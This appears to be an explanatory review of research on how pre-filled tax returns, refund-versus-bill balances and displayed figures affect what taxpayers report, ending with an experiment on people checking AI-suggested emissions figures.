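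The too-high form provides better evidence, because nobody could profit from keeping its error. Yet 28 participants (about 34% of their group) left the doubled payment in place and declared too much, which cost them at least £5 each. In the too-low group, 27 people (about 33%) kept the incorrect total. If most of them had been deliberately taking advantage, more people should have kept the too-low total than the too-high one. The similar shares suggest that many participants did not look closely or trusted the figure. However, 12 of the 27 also evaded elsewhere in the return, so at least some of them were paying attention.

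### Omission bias and what an error reveals

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by failing to act less harshly than the same harm caused by acting. Fonseca and Grimshaw cite an experiment by Teper and Inzlicht (2011) in which people cheated less in a maths quiz when cheating required an action. To cheat on a correctly pre-filled return, a taxpayer has to replace a true figure with a false one. If the pre-filled figure is too low, she only has to leave it, and she can blame the tax office for the mistake and still think of herself as honest.

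*Want honesty?* (2015), a news article on research into honesty and defaults, points out that people filling in a blank return can conveniently "forget" the box for investment income. Kotakorpi and Laamanen note that an empty box defaults to zero. A pre-filled figure that is too low may therefore lead to a more accurate return than a blank box if the person would otherwise have entered nothing, but a less accurate one if they would have looked up the right amount.

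A rival explanation is that a wrong figure shows taxpayers what the tax office doesn't know. The taxpayer who finds 3,000 in the box instead of 4,000 learns that her second client did not report his payment. Hiding that 1,000 now looks safer, even if she sees no moral difference between leaving a false figure and typing one. The Exeter briefing warns that such information could tempt people who would have been honest with a blank form. Participants in the experiment could see the gap especially clearly because the form listed the tax office's records, though an audit would still have uncovered the missing payment.

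These explanations lead to different predictions about what would help. If the cause is omission bias, requiring the taxpayer to type her own figure should reduce under-reporting, because it would then require an active lie. If the cause is what the form reveals about the office's records, typing would make little difference, since she would still know which payment the office missed. Omission bias applies only to the box with the wrong figure, while knowledge of the office's records could also affect what she enters in the blank boxes.

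Fonseca and Grimshaw also suggest that people took the errors as a sign that the tax authority was incompetent, and evaded more in response to errors in either direction. Their results offer little support for this explanation for the too-high form. An authority that counts a payment twice looks at least as incompetent as one that misses a payment, yet the share of people who under-reported was no higher on the too-high form than on the blank one.

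### A lock and two messages

Fonseca and Grimshaw added three features to the too-low form to see whether a different design could limit the damage. One feature, a lock, required participants to tick a box before editing the total and again to confirm their new figure. With the lock, the share of correct returns fell from 46% to 30%, and declared income also fell. An authority might add such a lock to protect correct data from tampering. In this test, it added steps for participants who wanted to correct the total and none for those who kept it. Honest participants took 56 seconds longer than on the unlocked form.

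Another version showed a constant message that most people in the participant's circumstances enter more than 40,000 and that lower values are more likely to lead to an audit. Participants had to tick a box to proceed. This version had no significant effect on correct returns or declared income, and it slowed honest participants by more than 90 seconds.

The same message worked better when it appeared only after someone had entered less than 40,000. Average declared income was 6,204 higher than on the plain too-low form, closing about two thirds of the gap with the blank form. The share of correct returns rose from 46% to 57%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Fonseca and Grimshaw conclude that the message reduced how much people evaded rather than how many people evaded. The threshold may have contributed to this, since anyone who raised their entry to just over 40,000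 could avoid the message and still leave out more than 12,000.

The message combined a comparison with other people and a warning about audits, so the experiment can't show which part worked. The message would also be hard for a tax office to copy. The researchers knew both the wrong total and the right one, so they could set the threshold between them, but a tax office that has missed a payment doesn't know that a total of 25,200 is suspicious. It would have to estimate the threshold from similar taxpayers, and would then send the warning to some honest people with low incomes.

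The evidence for the lock's effects is also statistically weak. The p-values for correct returns and declared income were 0.049 and 0.047, just below the usual limit of 0.05, in a paper that reports dozens of comparisons. The result is plausible but needs replication.

### Asking people to confirm their figures

A cheaper remedy is to ask people to confirm that each figure is accurate. Wilco van Dijk and his colleagues tested this in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*. Compliance was highest on correctly pre-filled returns, followed by blank returns, then returns that overstated the tax owed, and was lowest on returns that understated it. Asking for confirmation increased compliance only on returns that overstated the tax owed.

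The omission explanation does not easily account for this. Someone who confirms a figure she knows to be wrong has made a false statement, which should feel more like an act than leaving the figure alone. Yet asking taxpayers to confirm figures did not help when the error was in their favour. It seems to have reminded people to look, which is useful to those who would lose money by overlooking the error. Ticking a box may be too small an act to make a difference to people who benefit from the error.

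### When people know their own income

In Fonseca and Grimshaw's experiment, the income belonged to an invented person. In *Less cheating?*, Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch (2021) had 213 people in Cologne earn their own income by searching grids for two numbers that add up to ten. After six rounds, they declared the earnings from each round in a separate box. The tax rate was 25%. Each participant had a 30% chance of being audited, and anyone caught had to pay twice the tax they had evaded.

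Participants declared a share of their income that was 15.5 percentage points higher when the boxes contained correct figures than when they were blank. When the figures were too low, compliance was about the same as with blank boxes. When the figures were too high, compliance stayed at the same level as with correct figures.

Participants in Cologne changed more than 90% of the wrong figures, whereas about a third of Fonseca and Grimshaw's participants kept a wrong total. The results probably differed because of how easily people could notice an error and how much they cared about it. The Cologne participants had just earned the money, had noted the amounts on paper and could press a button to see them again. The instructions also asked them to check the form.

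People almost always lowered pre-filled figures that were too high, which would have meant paying extra tax. When a figure was too low, which would have saved them tax, they tended to leave it if the error was small and raise it if the error was large. For example, someone who had earned €5 might leave €4.80 in the box but change €1. Inattention can't explain this pattern, since most people evidently knew the true figures. Perhaps they could leave a small error and still feel honest, but not a large one.

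Fochmann and colleagues conclude that pre-filled forms are preferable to blank ones, because even forms with too-low figures did no worse than blank forms. Fonseca and Grimshaw found that forms with too-low figures did considerably worse. The size of the errors and the higher rate of correction in Cologne may explain part of the difference. A sample in which nearly everybody checks the figures will make pre-filling look safer than it is for people who don't check.

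The two experiments also measure compliance differently. Fochmann and colleagues used the share of income that people declared, so an overpayment doesn't lower the score. Fonseca and Grimshaw counted overpayments as errors, so their too-high form has the second-lowest share of correct returns in the table even though it raised the most revenue.

Pre-filling can help with deductions as well as income. In a separate experiment, *Combating overreporting of deductions in tax returns* (Fochmann, Hechtner and colleagues, 2021) found less evasion when the form already contained the deductions than when it was blank.

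### Evasion in the boxes that stay blank

Authorities can rarely fill in a whole return, and a correct figure in one box may affect what people enter in the next. In *Tax Reporting Behavior*, Bruner, Jones and colleagues (2015) had 383 American students file returns over 20 rounds. Some received forms pre-filled with the income known to the authority and a standard deduction, which was wrong a quarter of the time. The students had to enter their other income themselves, and the authority could discover it only through a full audit.

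| Form | Share of the unknown income that students reported |
|---|---|
| Blank | 86% |
| Correctly pre-filled | 77% |
| Pre-filled with too small a deduction | 77% |
| Pre-filled with too large a deduction | 73% |

Correct pre-filling made students less honest about income that was not pre-filled. Omission bias is a poor explanation, because students typed in that figure themselves and had no wrong value to leave in place. The result fits the idea that people learn from a form what the authority doesn't know. Bruner and colleagues also speculate that students concentrated their evasion on the one item left blank.

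The effect on total evaded tax was less clear. In a regression that controls for income, audit rates and other conditions, correct pre-filling increased it by 31 lab dollars a round, which was not statistically significant. A pre-filled deduction that was too large increased it by 81, about the average amount evaded over all rounds. But 750 lab dollars were worth one US dollar, so this increase was about 11 cents a round.

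Bruner and colleagues advise a tax agency that pre-fills returns to err on the side of overstating what people owe. The revenue results of the British experiment support this advice. The too-high form brought in the most tax, because about a third of the people who received it declared income that did not exist. An agency that made such errors deliberately would be collecting money from people who trusted the form or failed to check it.

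### Public opinion of the tax authority

Trust in the tax office could make people more or less likely to correct a wrong figure. They may assume the figure is right, or they may correct it because they want to treat the office fairly. Schwebke, Brink and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-Populated Tax Returns*, showed participants favourable or unfavourable public opinion about the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and about a pre-filling system, then had them file a simulated return. Participants who used the pre-filled return were less compliant than those who used blank tax software, but the gap narrowed when public opinion of both the IRS and the system was favourable.

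The result suggests that at least some participants recognised an error in their favour and were less willing to exploit it when others thought well of the IRS. If people had kept wrong figures mainly because they trusted the agency, a better opinion of it should have made them less compliant. Doxey, Lawson and Stinson also found lower compliance with pre-filled returns in some conditions (*The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*, 2021).

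### Pre-filled returns in Finland

Laboratory participants risk a few pounds or euros, whereas Kotakorpi and Laamanen studied real taxpayers in Finland. The country introduced pre-filled returns in stages from 1995, and 57% of the scheme's target population received one by 1997. Recipients no longer had to file a return if the form was complete and correct. Municipalities used different rules to choose recipients, so the researchers could compare each recipient with a similar person elsewhere who still had to file a full return.

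The tax office received the same reports from employers about both groups, so the comparison separates the effect of the new filing system, including the printed figures, from the effect of the office having the information. Studies in Denmark could not separate the two, because the people whose returns were pre-filled were also those whose income or deductions third parties reported.

| Item | Change in the share of people reporting it |
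|---|---|
| Wages, pre-filled | No significant change |
| Mortgage interest deduction, pre-filled | +5.1 percentage points |
| Other income, not pre-filled | −1.3 percentage points |
| Other deductions, not pre-filled | −12.6 percentage points |
| Wealth, not pre-filled | −3.4 percentage points |

People reported more of the pre-filled deductions and less of nearly everything else. The largest change was in deductions such as the cost of travelling to work, which over a quarter of previous claimants stopped claiming. Not claiming them cost people money, so the change is hard to explain as cheating.

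Kotakorpi and Laamanen considered two ways the form might change how risky evasion seems. Taxpayers might conclude that the tax office knows more than it has printed and evade less everywhere, or they might assume that it has printed everything it knows and evade more in the remaining boxes. Taxpayers reported less other income, which doesn't fit the first idea, and claimed less in deductions, which doesn't fit the second.

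They favour a simpler explanation based on effort. People who must file a return have to study the instructions anyway, so adding another small deduction takes little extra work. Those with a pre-filled form can skip the whole task. The items that disappeared were mostly small, which fits this explanation. If this is right, the effort of correcting a form includes finding out what might be missing from it.

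The Finnish data can't be used to measure evasion, because nobody knows x, the amount each taxpayer should have reported. A taxpayer who stopped claiming travel costs may have given up a false claim or lost money she was entitled to. Kotakorpi and Laamanen also had only the approved deductions, not the original claims, and no set of pre-filled figures they knew to be wrong. Their results therefore show what people reported but not whether it was true, which the laboratory experiments do show.

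The study found no significant effect on total taxable income or tax paid. It treats this as a sign that pre-filled returns are a good idea, since they also save work. But the estimated increase in taxable income, 324 Finnish marks, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −230 to 880. Claims for the deductions that were not on the form fell by 469 marks on average. That amount lies within the interval, so taxable income could have risen by the full value of the lost deductions without the study detecting it.

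### Pre-filling in the United States in 2026

An American tax return depends on much more than wages. In *Automatic Tax Filing*, Goodman and colleagues simulated pre-filling a large sample of 2019 returns, using that year's reports from third parties and each taxpayer's previous return. They estimate that the IRS could have filled in 66 to 75 million returns accurately, or 42% to 48% of the total. Accuracy was higher for people who had lower incomes, were unmarried or had fewer dependents. The simulation also indicated that 11 million people who had not filed were due refunds totaling $8.2 billion.

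Zucker and Given (2026) argue in *The Future of Tax Filing* that the IRS couldn't identify the 42% to 48% of taxpayers whose pre-filled returns would be correct. It doesn't know who has taken in a nephew, moved to another state or started paying for childcare. It therefore couldn't spare the people with correct returns the work of filing, although such estimates are commonly read to mean that it could. Every taxpayer would still have to check, and more than half would have something to correct.

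Missing information can leave a taxpayer worse off. In one of Zucker and Given's examples, a parent of three earns $15,000 in wages and $300 from gig work that nobody reports to the IRS. A return without the $300 would understate her tax credit by $135. Under the approach used in the experiments on too-low income, she would count as someone who benefits from the omission, but if she knew how the credit works, she could gain by correcting it.

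Late reports also cause errors. In Zucker and Given's example, the IRS calculates a refund on 1 April and a bank reports $8,000 of interest on 20 April. The taxpayer would then owe about $1,000 on a return that had looked finished. They recommend that pre-filling remain something taxpayers choose to use, so that people understand that the data may be incomplete and that they are responsible for the result.

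The US government has done little pre-filling. In 2024, Direct File, the IRS's free filing tool, could import a taxpayer's adjusted gross income from the previous year. In 2025, it could also import wage statements and several other items. The IRS did not offer the tool in the 2026 filing season. Zucker and Given still see it as the best basis for pre-filling, with more sources added over time, and argue against building a separate system for people with simple returns.

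Commercial tax software can also pre-fill a return, and some products now include AI assistants that read a taxpayer's documents and propose entries. None of the experiments described here tested such an assistant, and their results may not apply to one. If an assistant enters 3,000 because the taxpayer uploaded only one client's statement, the figure is as wrong as it would be if the tax office had entered it, and just as easy to leave unchanged. But the taxpayer learns nothing from it about what the office knows. An experiment could therefore help separate omission bias from the effect of learning what the office has missed by giving everyone the same too-low figure, and telling some people that it came from the tax office and others that it came from their own software.

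## Refund or bill: how the expected balance changes what people report

A tax return ends with a balance, the difference between the tax a person owes for the year and the tax she has already paid. Employers usually withhold tax from wages using standard tables, and the amount withheld rarely matches the tax owed exactly, so most people get a refund or a bill. Suppose two people each owe $8,000 for the year. One has paid $8,500 and gets $500 back, while the other has paid $7,500 and must send another $500. A deduction that cuts the tax by $10 leaves either of them $10 better off, so they have the same financial reason to look for the receipt that supports it.

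People with a bill seem to look harder for ways to lower their tax than people due a refund. The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. If people treat a balance of zero as their reference point, a refund feels like a gain and a bill feels like a loss. Saving $10 in tax would then increase a gain for someone due a refund and reduce a loss for someone with a bill, who would value the saving more.

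### Why some people stop at zero

*Quantifying Loss-Averse Tax Manipulation* (Rees-Jones, 2018) turned this idea into a model and tested it on tax records. In the model, a person due a refund values a dollar of tax reduction at 1, while a person who owes tax values it at λ, which is greater than 1. Each way of reducing tax also takes effort or carries risk, such as an hour spent looking for a receipt or a possible penalty for hiding income. People start with the most worthwhile reductions and stop when the next one isn't worth the effort or risk.

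In his example, λ is 2 and a taxpayer has six possible reductions that save $10 each, with costs equivalent to $5, $8, $12, $15, $18 and $22. A person with a large refund values each saving at $10, so she takes the first two and cuts her tax by $20. A person with a large bill values each saving at $20, so she takes the first five and cuts her tax by $50.

Someone with a small bill values reductions as the second person does until her balance reaches zero, and then as the first person does. Suppose she owes $40. The first four reductions bring her balance to zero, and each is worth $20 to her, which is more than it costs. The fifth costs $18 but would create a refund worth only $10 to her, so she stops. The table applies the same rule to other starting balances.

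| Balance before any reductions | Tax reductions taken | Balance reported |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | Refund of $20 |
| Bill of $10 | $20 | Refund of $10 |
| Bill of $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Bill of $30 | $30 | $0 |
| Bill of $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Bill of $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Bill of $60 | $50 | Bill of $10 |
| Bill of $70 | $50 | Bill of $20 |

If 100 people start at each balance, 400 people report zero and 100 report each of the other amounts. The 300 extra people at zero come from three $10 steps, or $30, which is the difference between the $50 and the $20. A researcher can therefore work out from the reported balances alone how much more tax people avoid when they owe.

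Real taxpayers can't always hit zero exactly. In the example, a person who starts with a bill of $35 stops at $5 because the next reduction is not worth making. The pile-up should therefore spread to small refunds and small bills. There should also be fewer large bills than the pattern of refunds would suggest. Everyone with a large bill has cut it by an extra $30, so people who report a bill of $100 would otherwise have reported $130, and larger bills are rarer. Rees-Jones used the pile-up and the shortage of large bills together to estimate the extra reduction.

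The pile-up doesn't show how large λ is, because strong loss aversion with costly reductions looks the same in tax records as mild loss aversion with cheap ones. For example, people would behave exactly the same way if λ were 4 and the last four reductions cost $16, $25, $34 and $44.

### American returns from 1979 to 1990

In a sample of 229,116 American returns from 1979 to 1990, Rees-Jones found a sharp spike at a balance of zero and smaller excesses nearby, from refunds of about $160 to bills of about $100. He estimated that people who owed money reduced their tax by $34 more than they would have if they had been due a refund (in 2016 dollars, with a 95% confidence interval of about $25 to $43). This estimate depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution without loss aversion. When he forced that distribution to be symmetric, the estimate rose to $91 but became very imprecise,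 and the curve fitted the data visibly worse.

These returns don't show how much of the $34 was evasion, because finding a forgotten donation receipt and hiding $100 of cash income both lower the balance. The extra reduction was larger among people who itemised their deductions ($46) than among those who didn't ($26), which suggests that legitimate deductions played a part. But taxpayers can also inflate deductions, and people who itemise tend to have higher incomes and more complicated finances.

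Rees-Jones calculates that the government would collect $1.4 billion more a year if people who owe were no more eager to cut their tax than people with refunds. This is roughly $34 for each of the 41 million returns that did not claim a refund in 2015, so it assumes that behaviour had not changed since the 1980s. In a policy brief, *Addressing Personal-Income-Tax Manipulation with Tools from Psychology*, Rees-Jones (2017) puts the tax that Americans owe but don't pay at over $400 billion a year. The extra reductions would account for about a third of one per cent of that gap, even if all of them were illegal.

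Several other explanations fit the records less well. Some people might hate writing a cheque to the government, whatever the amount. They would then reduce small bills to just past zero, leaving a gap where those bills had been, but Rees-Jones did not find one. Others might be short of cash, but the estimate was still $30 among people who reported interest from savings every year. A mistaken belief that any bill brings a penalty is also unlikely to explain the pattern, because the estimate was $42 among people who had owed money before and could have learned otherwise.

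People could also reach a zero balance by having more tax withheld during the year, which would change when they pay but not how much. Rees-Jones found no sign of this. After he adjusted for the year and each person's usual prepayments, taxpayers who owed money had prepaid about $530 less than those with refunds.

### Whether people choose their balance

Another objection is that people who plan to underreport may also arrange to have too little tax withheld, because they know their final liability will be small. Bills would then be correlated with evasion without causing it. This is a serious problem for older studies that only compared the honesty of people with bills and people with refunds, but less so for the pile-up, since someone who wanted to evade as much as possible would have no reason to stop at a zero balance.

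Swedish records provide a better test because taxpayers receive a preliminary balance before they can add deductions. The tax agency sends it with a pre-filled return each spring. Engström, Nordblom and colleagues (2011) studied 3.6 million of these taxpayers in *Loss evasion and tax aversion*. They excluded people who had asked for individual withholding or made advance payments, since those people could have influenced their own balance.

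The researchers looked at claims for "other expenses for earning employment income", such as tools or safety clothes that an employer had not paid for. Among people with small refunds, just under 4% claimed this deduction, regardless of the refund's exact size. Among people with bills, the share was higher and rose with the amount they owed.

To address any remaining self-selection, Engström and colleagues used the rounding in the withholding tables. Swedish municipalities set tax rates to two decimal places, but employers withhold at whole percentages. On a taxable income of SEK 300,000, an employer who withholds 31% takes SEK 510 too much if the true rate is 30.83%, and SEK 360 too little if it is 31.12%. People are unlikely to choose where to live based on these differences. The balances caused by rounding also affected whether people claimed the deduction.

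A later study, *Multiple Misbehaving* (Engström, Nordblom and Stefánsson, 2018), followed 4.1 million Swedes from 1999 to 2006 and compared the same people across years. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a general willingness to cheat. The effect of owing money remained strong.

In random audits, officials rejected 90% to 95% of the Swedish claims. The rejected claims were not necessarily all evasion, because some people may have misunderstood the rules or had real expenses that did not qualify. Small invalid claims carried no fine and auditors rarely checked them, so people were not taking a risk by making them. Engström and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "tax aversion".

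The 2011 study also put λ at 2.17, close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in laboratory experiments. In its model, λ is the share of people with large enough bills who claim the deduction, divided by the share of people with refunds who do. This ratio equals λ only if the costs of claiming are uniformly distributed across people. With another distribution, the same shares would give a different λ, which is the problem Rees-Jones identified.

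Contrary to the simple model, the 2018 study found no increase in claims where the Swedish marginal tax rate rose, after accounting for the balance. The rate rose from about 31% to 51% above an income of SEK 306,000, so a SEK 1,000 deduction saved about SEK 310 just below the threshold and SEK 510 just above it. If people weighed the saving against the burden of claiming, and that burden was spread evenly, a saving 65% larger should have produced about 65% more claims. Swedes seem to have responded to whether they owed money but not to how much the deduction would save them. They may not have known their marginal rate, although the papers that came with the return did indicate whether they paid the higher tax. Studies of German and Austrian taxpayers have found that deductions do respond to tax rates, so the Swedish result may not hold elsewhere.

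### Withholding as a default

The people who write the withholding tables partly decide who gets a refund, because employers apply the tables unless an employee asks for a change. Jones (2010), in *Inertia and Overwithholding*, found that American filers had offset less than 30% of a change in their expected refund after one year, and about half after three.

Suppose a new table withholds $300 less a year from someone who would have received a $100 refund. If she does nothing, she will owe $200. If she offsets 30% of the change after a year, she will still owe $110, and after three years, when she has offset half, she will owe $50. Her income and liability haven't changed, but she now has a bill each spring. Low-income workers who received the earned income tax credit reacted even less, offsetting no more than 2% of a change in their tax liability. Few people seem to manage their withholding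 closely, which also weakens the objection about planned evasion, at least for employees.

A government could use the default to give nearly everyone a refund and so discourage people from reducing their tax. In Rees-Jones's sample, 77% already received one. Taxpayers who get refunds have in effect lent the government money without interest. Rees-Jones cites a later estimate by Jones that this costs them an average of $80 a year in 2016 dollars, and points out that the $34 in tax reductions that people don't pursue raises this by 42%. Whether that $34 is a further cost to an honest taxpayer depends on which reductions she gives up. If she doesn't claim a real donation, for example, she loses money the law allows her to keep.

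Routine refunds may also stop feeling like gains. Someone who gets $1,000 back every year may come to count on it, so a $600 refund could feel like a $400 loss.

### Last year's refund as the reference point

Germany is a useful place to study this possibility because about 87% of wage earners who filed a return for 2010 received a refund. In *Framing and Loss Aversion in Tax Reporting Behavior*, Diller and Kühne therefore used the previous year's outcome as the reference point. Using tax records from 2005 to 2010, they matched people whose tax situation had worsened since the year before with similar people whose situation had not. The first group claimed more for work materials and other job-related expenses.

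The German data show the amounts people claimed but not whether the claims were true. Diller and Kühne chose these deductions because taxpayers have some control over them, and describe the behaviour as tax planning or avoidance. Some of it was probably just better record-keeping by people with a new reason to keep receipts. German tax software may strengthen the comparison with last year because it pre-fills the new return with last year's figures for the taxpayer to update. An old figure can therefore be both the default for one field and a standard for judging the whole result.

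Laboratory experiments avoid self-selection because the researcher decides who gets a refund. Diller and Kühne list six experiments in which participants with a bill complied less than those with a refund. But Schadewald (1989) found that participants' choices did not depend on whether they had a refund or a bill, or on how that balance differed from what they expected. Martinez-Vazquez, Harwood and Larkins (1992) also failed to confirm the effect. Many of these experiments used students and invented tax returns, so a bill may not have felt like much of a loss.

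Participants may also bring their own reference points. Copeland and Cuccia (2002), whose work Diller and Kühne discuss, argue that experienced taxpayers have expectations from earlier years and may not adopt those that researchers give them. They found that both the current balance and the results of previous returns influenced reporting. *Reference Points, Mental Accounting, and Taxpayer Compliance* (2023), a field study of people questioned immediately after filing, found that aggressive filing depended on how the refund or bill compared with what they had expected. If reference points differ between people, studies that use only a zero balance as the reference point will miss part of the effect.

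### Round refunds and tax agents in Australia

Australian tax returns suggest that taxpayers, or the agents who prepare their returns, like to avoid a bill and also like round numbers. Breunig, Deutscher and Hamilton (2022) found in *Hundreds and thousands* that a typical taxpayer in 2018 was 84% more likely to be owed A$1 than to owe A$1, and 70% more likely to be owed A$1,000 than A$999. Loss aversion around zero can't explain the second figure, since both amounts are refunds.

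The pile-ups at round numbers grew steadily. In 1991 there was no significant pile-up at multiples of A$100. Breunig and colleagues doubt that people's preferences changed much, and attribute the growth to electronic returns and tax agents, which make it easier to find another deduction. A larger pile-up can mean that people care more about the threshold or that they can reach it more easily, so its size is a poor measure of how strongly people dislike a bill.

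About two thirds of Australian filers use a tax agent. Clients whose refund was at or just above a round number were more likely to stay with their agent, although they did not pay higher fees. Among people who changed agents, a one-standard-deviation increase in how much the agent's clients' balances clustered at zero raised a person's refund by A$41. This clustering costs the government only a few million dollars a year, but the researchers estimate that a general difference of this size between agents would amount to A$600 million or more across all taxpayers.

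Of the items on the return, the change of agent had its largest and most precisely estimated effect on deductions for work-related expenses. The Australian tax office's random checks have found these claims the most likely to need correction. High-bunching agents also reported lower income on items that are expensive to audit. Both findings suggest that some of the extra refunds were unlawful, but the researchers couldn't tell false claims from true ones that a less diligent agent would have missed.

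### Software that shows a running balance

On a paper form, the balance appears only after the last calculation. Many tax programs instead show a refund or bill at the top of the screen and update it after every entry. In Social Science Space, Brink describes an experiment he ran with Lorraine Lee to test whether this status bar influences what people report. They gave participants a hypothetical return with either a refund or a bill and asked how much cash income they would report.

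Seeing the expected balance while filling in a return might change what people report. They learn whether they are due a refund while they still have income and deductions to enter. They can also see how each entry changes the total, which makes it easier to stop when the balance reaches zero or a round refund.

Second, the display can create a new reference point. Suppose someone enters her wages and the tax withheld from them, and the screen shows a refund of $1,200. She then has to enter $1,000 of cash income, which is taxed at 22%, and the refund falls to $980. If her reference point is zero, she still has a gain, and each dollar of the $220 has a weight of 1. If she already thinks of the $1,200 as hers, the $220 is a loss, and each dollar has a weight of λ. The program could avoid this by asking about cash income first or by hiding the balance until the return is complete. The loss-aversion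 account predicts that either change would lead people with refunds to report more of their cash income.

### Pre-filled returns and cash income

A pre-filled return can have the same effect as the $1,200 on the screen, since it may show a complete result before the taxpayer adds anything. Doxey and colleagues studied this in two online experiments based on an American proposal for pre-filled returns. Some participants completed a return themselves, and others received one the government had filled in. The difficult item was income without a paper trail, such as cash tips.

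Participants whose pre-filled return left out this income complied less than those who completed their own return, while participants whose pre-filled return included an estimate of it complied more. The researchers also found evidence that pre-filling removed the usual difference between people with refunds and people with bills. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Decision Reference Points*, an earlier conference abstract, lists this result among the hypotheses for an experiment with 297 experienced taxpayers. *Bucknell's Lawson Studies Benefits of Prefilled Federal Tax Returns* (Ferlazzo, 2021) reports that the published study had a national sample of more than 1,000.

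Lawson, one of the researchers, attributes the first result to omission bias: "People might not be inclined to lie, but they might not correct a lie." The same bias can explain why the estimate helped, because a person who wants to hide her tips has to delete the estimate. But it doesn't explain why it stopped mattering whether people expected a refund or a bill. Doxey and colleagues suggest that pre-filling changes the reference point.

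To see how this could work, suppose a waiter has $1,000 in cash tips, on which he owes $200 in tax, and λ is 2. He measures gains and losses from zero on a blank return, and from the balance already shown on a pre-filled one. The table shows how much hiding the tips is worth to him, assuming the $200 isn't enough to turn a refund into a bill or a bill into a refund.

| | Blank return | Pre-filled, tips left out | Pre-filled, tips included |
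|---|---|---|---|
| He expects a refund | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| He expects a bill | 400 | 400 | 200 |

With a blank return, a taxpayer who hides his tips protects part of a gain if he expects a refund, but prevents a larger loss if he expects a bill. When a pre-filled return omits the tips, declaring them makes the result worse than the one he was shown, so he experiences a loss whether he expects a refund or a bill. When the return includes them, deleting them improves on the result he was shown, so he experiences a gain in both cases. A change in reference point can therefore produce all three findings without omission bias.

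The two explanations differ in what they predict for people with bills. According to the table, a pre-filled return that leaves out the tips makes hiding them more attractive only to people with refunds, because people with bills already face a value of 400. If omission bias is the cause, people with bills should also become less honest. Measuring the effect separately in each group would help show which explanation is better. A third possibility is that many participants accepted the pre-filled return without thinking about the balance, in which case a refund and a bill would lead to the same report.

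Swedish evidence suggests that pre-filling does not always remove the difference. Swedish taxpayers also receive a pre-filled return that shows a balance, yet across millions of records, those who owe money claim more deductions. If people had judged their outcome against the printed balance instead of zero, a deduction would have counted as a gain for everyone, and the share of claimants should not have started to rise at zero. People may still compare their outcome with zero because refunds are a public event in Sweden. Engström and colleagues describe newspapers that treat the final tax statements like a national lottery, which would keep people's attention on whether they get money back.

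The studies also measured different decisions. The Swedish taxpayers decided whether to claim a deduction with real money at stake, while the American participants decided whether to report cash income in an online experiment. Pre-filling may reduce the difference between refunds and bills without removing it. The Swedish studies can't rule this out because they had no group with blank returns, and the online experiment could have missed a remaining difference. The finding that pre-filling removed the difference is therefore less secure than the finding that people reported less when the return left out their cash income.

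Lawson stresses that the tax authority's estimate has to be accurate, but cash tips are hard to estimate because nobody reports them to the authority. An average for waiters in the same city would be too low for some and too high for others. A waiter who earned less than the estimate would have to notice the error and lower the government's figure to avoid overpaying.

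## When AI fills in the value and a person checks it

When a tax office pre-fills a taxpayer's income, it copies a number that somebody reported. If the number is wrong, one of the taxpayer's clients sent a wrong report or none at all, and the taxpayer can work out which. An AI system often has no stored answer to copy, so it infers the value from a document, a photograph or a conversation. It can get the value wrong even when the document contains the right one.

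Errors in AI-filled values are hard to search for because they don't follow one pattern. When a client fails to report a payment to the tax office, the pre-filled return understates the taxpayer's income, and a taxpayer who knows this can look for the missing payment. By contrast, an AI system that reads tables may take a number from the wrong row on one page and swap two digits on the next. Both results look plausible because they are believable in size and have the right unit. If the screen doesn't show where a number came from, the reviewer has to find it in the source again to check it.

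### Checking one emissions figure

The experiment by Beck and colleagues used this kind of task. Companies report greenhouse gas emissions in three categories: direct emissions from their operations (Scope 1), emissions from the electricity they buy (Scope 2) and other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel (Scope 3). One screen showed a suggested figure of 533 for the 2020 Scope 3 emissions of Jelmoli, a Swiss department store, with the company's own table below it.

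To check the figure, a worker finds 533 in the Scope 3 row, under 2020, next to 869 for 2019. She then has to apply the rules printed under the table, which require the figure to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount in tonnes, and fit the official definition of the scope.

A suggestion of 869 would have come from the wrong year, and 353 would have had two digits swapped. A reviewer can catch both errors by comparing the suggestion with the table. But a figure that covers only one country's offices could come from the right cell and still break the rules. Workers caught about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or scope, nearly the same share as for typos, but a far smaller share of the definition errors. Finding the suggested number in the source can therefore reassure a reviewer who hasn't checked whether it fits the definition.

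Workers also rejected correct figures. The suggestion for BlackBerry's Scope 2 emissions was correct, but only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Companies can calculate these emissions using either the average emissions from electricity on the local grid or their own electricity contracts. On average, workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

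### Effort, early errors, pay and attitudes

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task, which gave eight groups. When workers rejected a figure, some had to type the correct one, while others only had to click. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could earn a bonus for accuracy. A week earlier, some of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

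| | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers had to type a correction | More | Fewer | 68%, compared with 66% |
| First three suggestions were wrong | No clear change | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No clear change |
| Bonus for accuracy | No clear change | Slightly more | No clear change |
| Worker viewed AI more favourably | More | Fewer | Lower |

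The effort account of defaults predicts the result in the first column for typed corrections. Accepting a figure took one click in both versions, but rejecting it took more work when workers had to type a correction. The small rise in accuracy is less expected, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for other worker characteristics. It came from a drop in false alarms, perhaps because some workers who were about to reject a correct figure looked for a replacement and found the same number.

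Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong and three were right, so accuracy could rise only if the rate of false alarms fell by more than four thirds of the rise in the rate of accepted errors. If only five in 100 values were wrong, a much smaller fall would be enough. An organisation that extracts mostly correct figures could therefore make corrections more laborious, see its accuracy improve and not notice that people were accepting more of the rare errors.

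The early errors had no effect, which counts against the idea that people give less weight to a source that has been wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either already held firm views about AI or judged each figure on its own. Workers may also have missed some of the early errors and so could not learn from them.

The bonus was too small to be a good test of whether pay improves accuracy. Workers received a fixed £1.95, and the most accurate 10% received another £0.75, so the bonus was worth about 7.5 pence to an average worker. A professional who could lose a client over a wrong figure has a much stronger incentive to be accurate.

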